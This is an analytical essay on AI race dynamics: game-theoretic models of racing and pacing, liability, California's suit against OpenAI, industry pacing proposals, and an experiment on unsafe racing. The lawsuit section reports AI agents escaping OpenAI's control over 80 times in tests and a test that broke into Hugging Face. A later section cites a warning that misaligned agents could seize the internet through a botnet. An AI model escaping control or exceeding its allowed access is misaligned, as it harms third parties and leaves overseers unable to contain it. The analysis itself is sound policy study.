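Suppose each lab puts half of its computing power into research and considers finishing one month later. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three labs slowed down, each month of delay would reduce this hazard by about 0.083 and raise the labs' expected payoffs by about 8.3 percent. A lab that slows down alone achieves only a third of this reduction, which raises its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. But delay also lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because it receives its money later, and by 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely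 to win the prize. These losses cancel the gain, so no lab has a reason to change its speed.

A rule that slowed all three labs equally would change this calculation. No lab would lose ground to the others, so a month's delay would lose them only 0.25 percent and bring the full gain of 8.3 percent. The labs would do best to keep adding months until another month gained them only 0.25 percent, which would mean taking 69 months instead of 18.

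Gan then removes each cause of haste separately. The table's figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival times to the research share in that row.

| Cause of haste | Computing power for research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
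| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the risk has already fallen to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. When a lab counts only a third of the danger, it gives each advantage from speed three times as much weight in its decision.

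The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous to begin with:

| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an assumption of the scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The research share of 50 percent is another assumption, and only the 69 months is a result. Gan also chose how strongly the prize rewards speed, rather than measuring it, using the value that makes the labs put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore had to attribute to the contest whatever part of the labs' haste the other motives could not explain.

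Gan's model is weak evidence that real developers are hurrying because of the prize, since they may think the danger is small. Its equations imply that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize. But if labs understand that the danger is large, the model does show that their speed is hard to explain without something like a contest.

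Sixty-nine months may not be the best pace for society either, because Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff and leaves out both everyone else's losses and customers' benefits from better AI. Putting 0.06 percent of computing power into research is close to stopping. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the labs would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

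Spending more on safety without limiting speed reduces the risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. By this reasoning, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow somewhat too, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

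#### Why publishing everything slows the labs

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each of them published all its findings about capability at once. In the model, sharing keeps all the labs at the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so working faster does not improve its chance of winning the prize. This may seem surprising, since scientists usually share results to make faster progress.

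Sharing also removes the hazard externality. A lab that slows down on its own normally bears the whole delay but removes only a third of the danger. If the labs share a frontier, its slowdown still removes a third of the danger but delays every lab by only a third as much. Because each lab's delay is now in proportion to the danger it removes, it weighs the two as the whole industry would.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances at the labs' average effort, so three labs that pool their findings go no faster than one lab working alone at the same rate. This leaves out the usual reason for sharing research, which is to make faster progress. Gan points out that real labs would publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign competitors would read the results. The model also covers only the danger of misalignment, and not the possibility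 that published methods could help someone plan an attack.

### What can make a developer pay

Liability law comes in two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Strict liability sounds tougher, but Shavell finds that negligence works better on companies that can't pay in full. Return to the developer worth $1 trillion, and suppose that the law requires the $5 billion precaution. These are the company's expected costs:

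| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Negligence | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Under strict liability, the company pays for the precaution and still has a 0.9 percent chance of losing everything. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees it from liability altogether, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But if the chance of disaster without the precaution were below 0.5 percent, the company's expected loss would be less than the $5 billion the precaution costs, and it would do better financially to skip the precaution.

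Negligence also requires a court to decide how much care is enough, even though AI developers disagree about which precautions work. A company that meets the standard doesn't have to pay for any harm that still occurs, so it has too much incentive to pursue risky projects. Florida is suing under both rules. Its claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General blames the alleged harms, many of them to minors, on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and wants OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to be personally liable. Personal liability may make executives more careful, but even a billionaire's fortune would add little to the money available after a trillion-dollar disaster.

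Insurance could make a company face more of the harm it might cause, because the premium would reflect losses greater than its assets. But this also makes insurance a poor deal for the company. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require companies to buy insurance anyway. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful the company is, and weakens the incentive to be careful if they can't. An insurer could probably check whether a developer's test computers are connected to the internet, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the staff take alarms seriously at night.

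Insurers can also cap payouts or exclude whole categories of loss, and none could cover a $10 trillion disaster. Insurance is therefore most useful for accidents that would bankrupt a developer but not its insurer.

Customers can punish a developer without going to court, but they mostly react to harm that affects them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI's customers little direct reason to leave. Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked. Hugging Face's customers did have reason to complain, because the intruders had reached five of their datasets.

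Investors put less pressure on companies to prevent accidents than the size of their investments might suggest. A share price should fall after an accident by roughly what investors expect the company to lose in damages, fines and sales. Harm to strangers need not lower the price if the company will never have to pay for it, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time of the break-in. If it listed on a stock market, its share price would fall after an expensive accident, but its shareholders might also object to delays that lose money.

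### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. He also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is close to an economist's complaint about an externality.

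The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, he says OpenAI told investigators that agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests, although it had made only 27 of those cases public.

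The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled. OpenAI is probably more threatened by the state's other demands, which are restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would make the company change how it works.

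Those orders matter because damages are a bad measure of a near miss. The break-in seems to have done limited damage, so paying for it would cost OpenAI little, even if the same lapse could have led to something far worse. An order to stop a nuisance can address the danger itself, but it binds only one developer. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If he is right, an order that slowed only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to take the same risks. That is a reason to want rules for the whole industry, though it does not excuse any failure in OpenAI's precautions.

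The case had only just begun in late November, and no court had ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when he filed, according to Boone, but their suits were over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, especially children. Those cases involve people who can describe what happened to them, and courts are used to handling that kind of harm.

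### Why Waymo pays sooner

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, faces stronger pressure, though the dangers its cars pose are much smaller. The cars have driven enough miles for their safety to be measured. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Regulators and passengers can compare that figure with next year's.

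Even with this record, Waymo had to stop driving on freeways twice in 2026. It paused in May after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction, and was returning by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Its cars then drove into work zones again, and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

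The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it gave up freeway trips, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, so it lost this business because of a danger, not an injury. The earlier pause had not fixed the problem, which shows that even strong incentives do not guarantee a solution, though they did keep the company from ignoring the problem for long.

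The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needed its permission to operate. The DMV also knew whose cars were at fault and had evidence from several similar incidents. OpenAI did not need a permit to run its July test, so California investigated for weeks and then went to court. Bonta says OpenAI did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told the company days later.

Track records are even less informative when disasters are rare. If one AI developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a more careful one has a 0.5 percent chance, their chances of a clean record after ten years are about 90 percent and 95 percent. Customers and insurers could not tell the two apart by their results, and the careless developer would have saved ten years of spending on precautions. The record would become informative only after a catastrophe had already harmed people.

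*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on who knows more about the danger, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. For ordinary car crashes, the second and third factors favor lawsuits, since a company like Waymo can pay for a crash and an injured pedestrian knows whom to sue. After an AI catastrophe, the developer might be bankrupt, the cause might be untraceable, and in the worst case there would be no courts to hear a claim.

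The best argument for keeping liability is that a frontier developer usually knows much more about its models than a regulator does. A regulator may require useless precautions and miss important ones, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation can make companies guard against vast harms when they otherwise wouldn't, and liability can deal with the many smaller dangers that regulators don't know about.

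## When competing developers hold back

A disaster that destroyed the AI industry would ruin every company in it, including the leader, so even companies that care only about profit should slow down before the danger gets too great. This is the best reason to doubt that competition leads to catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, undermines safety research, and may not give the winner a decisive advantage.

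The teams in the Armstrong model race even though a disaster would ruin them all, but unlike real developers, they cannot respond to one another. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

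### The point at which a company stops

In the model, two companies develop a technology at the same speed. Each chooses when to stop and cannot restart. A company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either company is still developing, a disaster may end all profits for both. Only further development creates this risk, so it disappears once both have stopped, and they can keep earning money from what they have built.

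Each extra moment of development raises all of a company's future profits by some proportion, but also puts all of them at risk. Write π for profit and λ for the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes. Two companies that have both reached technology level t are ready to stop once

∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ(t),

or, in words, once the proportional gain from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. Suppose a company expects another year of steady progress to double its future profits. By this rule, it keeps going until that year carries a 50 percent chance of disaster. If another year would add only 10 percent, it stops at a chance of about 9 percent.

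Competition cannot make the companies develop past this point if each sees immediately when the other stops. Once one stops, the other no longer gains enough from continuing to justify the danger, so it stops too. Since both companies know this, either can stop without falling behind.

But companies may stop very late. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company whose rival never got started would stop after running a total risk of 44 percent. Two evenly matched companies would stop only after a total risk of 78 percent, because a small lead is worth more against a close rival. The model counts only the companies' profits, and Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers for illustration. Still, the example shows that a company acting in its own interest, with perfect information about its rival, can run a risk that everyone else would find unacceptable.

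Another of their examples starts where the danger already outweighs the gain. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster annually. The paper's formulas give a company these payoffs, in years of current profit:

| | Rival stops | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Company never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

In a coordination problem, a company does better to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better to race whatever its rival does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Fudenberg and Koh's model depends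 on such estimates. If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. If the danger is high, the companies face a coordination problem, which they can solve with enough information and trust.

### Slow news and distrust

A company that stops first is betting that its rival will follow. In the example, the company gets 10 if its rival notices at once and follows, and 0.74 if the rival never stops. Racing forever would give it 1.18, so stopping is the better choice if there is at least a 5 percent chance that the rival will follow. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, a disaster will probably come first. Stopping ahead of a rival that would follow is then worth only 3.24, and the chance that the rival is willing to follow must be at least 17 percent for stopping to be better than racing.

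Fudenberg and Koh model distrust as each company's belief that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the two-year delay, they get the following results:

- If each company puts the chance that its rival is rational below 9 percent, every equilibrium is an endless race, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational companies can stop together on a known date, but neither will go first. An endless race is also an equilibrium.
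- Above 17 percent, an endless race between two rational companies becomes unlikely. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the probability is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so high. Slow news does little harm on its own. If both companies are certain that the other is rational, an endless race becomes an equilibrium in this example only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Distrust is the more serious problem, and even a rational rival can cause it. Both companies in the model know how large the danger is, but a real company that sincerely believed it was small would also keep going.

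Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 years, they can agree to stop on a fixed date, because waiting to check on the rival would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

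All of this assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing models stay dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh show that a company should compare its gain with λ′/(r + λ), where r is its discount rate, λ is the current hazard, and λ′ is how quickly the hazard grows. The higher the current hazard, the less the company has to lose and the less reason it has to stop. Suppose a company has a discount rate of 10 percent, and a further step of development would add two percentage points to the annual hazard. If there was no hazard before, the step costs the company about 20 percent of its value. If the hazard was already 30 percent, the step costs only about 5 percent, and the company would take it for a 10 percent rise in profits.

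Fear of catastrophe can restrain companies in *Racing to Ruin* but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because the models differ in what a company expects to achieve by holding back. In *Strategic Preemption*, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each company's decision, leaving only the fear that a rival will get there first. In *Racing to Ruin*, one company's stop can cause the other to stop, which removes the danger.

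### Slowing down without stopping

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. It is a more common proposal in the industry than stopping for good, which few people propose. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the maximum speed. In the model, there is no danger while the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Companies that pace themselves advance together at the same speed as safety research, while companies that race soon outrun it.

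Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, λ. (If the danger grows during the race, the paper converts it into an equivalent constant hazard.)

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
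- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The term 1 − g is the speed a company gives up by pacing. When both companies pace, each loses some profit from its own slower progress but gains some from its rival's, so its net loss per unit of speed given up is α − β. A company that paces while its rival races loses the full α per unit. In the middle range, the danger is high enough to justify pacing when the rival also paces, but not pacing alone.

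With the profit rates from the earlier example (α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), a constant hazard, and years as the unit of time, the boundaries are these annual chances of disaster:

| Speed of safety research, as a share of maximum speed | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 31% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The first column of results weakens the objection that shared ruin will keep companies careful. Companies hold back when the danger is high by their own standards, but in the middle row they would race at an 11 percent annual chance of ruin. The table also gives a reason to invest in safety research beyond its direct benefits, because the faster the research advances, the less profit companies give up by waiting for it. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to extra safety spending by going faster, which undoes part of the benefit.

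In the middle range, the companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing. The threat is weaker if they can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A company can race in secret throughout the lag and keep the resulting lead even after its rival starts to race.

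Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the middle row of the table, if companies discount future profits at 30 percent a year, pacing can survive a lag of up to four and a half years when the annual chance of disaster is 18 percent. When the chance is 14 percent, the limit is about 14 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, track their progress from inside.

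### Knowing where a rival stands

In the Armstrong model, information has the opposite effect. The danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend that model by adding luck. Their competitors are two states, and the one with the better performance, k (capability minus safety), no longer wins for certain. State 1 wins with probability

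e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and an 88 percent chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Learning a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the danger, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They cite the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

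These results are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's. Competitors in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed limit gives that company's rivals a reason to keep to it too. A published ranking that shows two companies nearly tied may make them hurry. Ideally, evaluators would therefore report on compliance promptly and say less about who is ahead, although it may be hard to report compliance without revealing who is ahead.

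### What one company can achieve alone

If one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that devices for making such commitments can leave companies better off in some market conditions. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint also lowers risk, but only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

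Both models contradict the familiar argument that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone because rivals would take its place. They also suggest that a company has more influence if its rivals believe it will keep its word. Promises are easy to make, so rivals would presumably look at what the company has given up in the past and whether it kept its promises when they became expensive.

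In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability. They were given it to help secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Holding the model back presumably cost Anthropic some sales. But in June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

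The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent, but Moonshot did give up some capability. Two weeks later it published the model's weights, and no company can monitor how people use a model after that.

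Both companies were guarding against misuse. Neither decided against building a powerful model, and limits on release do nothing to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. A delay in training is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. Amodei disclosed one at Anthropic on November 30, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, though he is an interested party. A delay cannot influence competitors until they hear about it.

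Companies have also retreated from earlier promises. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety procedures. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

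Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that these changes may not show safety promises giving way to competition. The companies in the paper keep to a slower pace by each threatening to race if the other does. A company that promises to stay slow whatever happens gives its rival no such reason to hold back. OpenAI's clause makes a poor threat, however, because it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless but does not require OpenAI to tighten them when a competitor is careful. If every developer had a clause like this, the least careful one could allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

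### Calls for limits on everyone

While companies were weakening their promises to stop even if others did not, many of their leaders began to ask for shared limits. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The next day, Axios reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

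In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

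Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, so they could check its practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with some evaluators. Amodei wrote that the limits on the rate of progress would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, is presumably one obstacle.

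This division fits the theory well. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind, and their presence shortens the time before rivals learn of a secret race. A speed limit is worth much more, but a company that accepts one could fall behind unless everyone else accepts it too. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call by September 14. They had little to lose, since no one had yet asked them to slow down by any particular amount.

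On September 29, the leaders of six large American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signers included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the White House was considering making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

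Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is harsh on the outside audits, which could help companies trust one another. But the Accord set no limit on speed, so audits cannot show whether a company is keeping to one.

Two months later, on November 30, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

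Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A lab might then stay within the limit while its models became much better at carrying out tasks. This is a serious flaw, because a company that complied on paper could still be racing, and its rivals would have no reason to trust the measure. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. This is a small example of the disclosure between direct competitors that, according to the theory, restraint requires.

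Amodei's November essay proposes putting limits into law. Besides risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, he wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules for the pace of frontier development in general. He also defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which competition spreads good practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. This may well work for practices that job candidates can see and care about. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

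### China, incumbents and good faith

Critics called the July statement naive about China, since an agreement among American companies would do little good if Chinese developers overtook them. Within days of the Accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president did not want to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety. His summit with Xi Jinping had produced some progress, including, by Amodei's account, steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. But a hotline falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development, and the two governments probably distrust each other more than companies in the same city do.

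The objection is weaker as a claim about what China would do later. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the company that is behind always races until it catches up, and both slow down only after that. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the fact that Chinese developers are racing while behind doesn't show that they would keep racing after they caught up. But it would also mean that the United States might have to let its lead shrink before China had a reason to pace, which few American politicians would accept. Amodei would not accept it either, since he wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation on safety.

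A second suspicion is that large companies want rules in order to keep out smaller ones. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. They could be right even if he is sincere, but that depends partly on the rule. Compulsory audits have fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up, so they tend to protect incumbents. A limit on the capability of the most advanced models restrains the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. An established company that asks for such a limit is harder to accuse of self-interest, unless it expects to be overtaken.

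The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The request need not be hypocritical, since a company can lose by stopping alone but gain if everyone stops.

On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers also point to the dropped pause commitments. By the organizers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

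Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Without a published test for that conclusion, outsiders, including competitors, cannot tell what evidence would make the company stop. The 2023 policy had at least tied a pause to a comparison between capabilities and safety procedures. Embedded evaluators may be able to report that Anthropic is breaking a commitment, but only if the commitment is specific enough for them to identify a breach.

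## How people judge risk in a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies know how dangerous the next step is and choose the response that best serves their interests. Real managers have to guess at the danger, often while watching a rival. Competition can make a risk worth taking even for people who dislike risk, and it may also lead people to underestimate the risk.

### A race between strangers

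In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a game based on races that Han and other researchers had simulated. They paired strangers online to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could then see each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average.

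The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 points, with more for an Unsafe choice. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

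If each player makes the same choice in every round, the paper's formulas give these average earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 60 percent group, a player earns more points by matching a rival who always chooses the same option, whether Safe or Unsafe. A player does not have to like risk to match an Unsafe rival, because the alternative is to lose the race and finish with about 5 points. A player who always chooses Safe is also easy to exploit. In a nine-round race, a rival can beat them by half a step with a single Unsafe choice, which carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the 90 percent group.

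The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. In the 90 percent group, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned nearly nine times as much as a pair that always chose Unsafe. The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles each person picked, to predict choices in the race, but it did not.

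People in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality.

The rival's last move predicted choices much better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means a 70 percent chance instead of 50. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it again later.

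Falling behind, which gives the paper its title, had a less certain effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. The pattern disappeared or reversed after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, perhaps partly because people who take more risks tend to get ahead.

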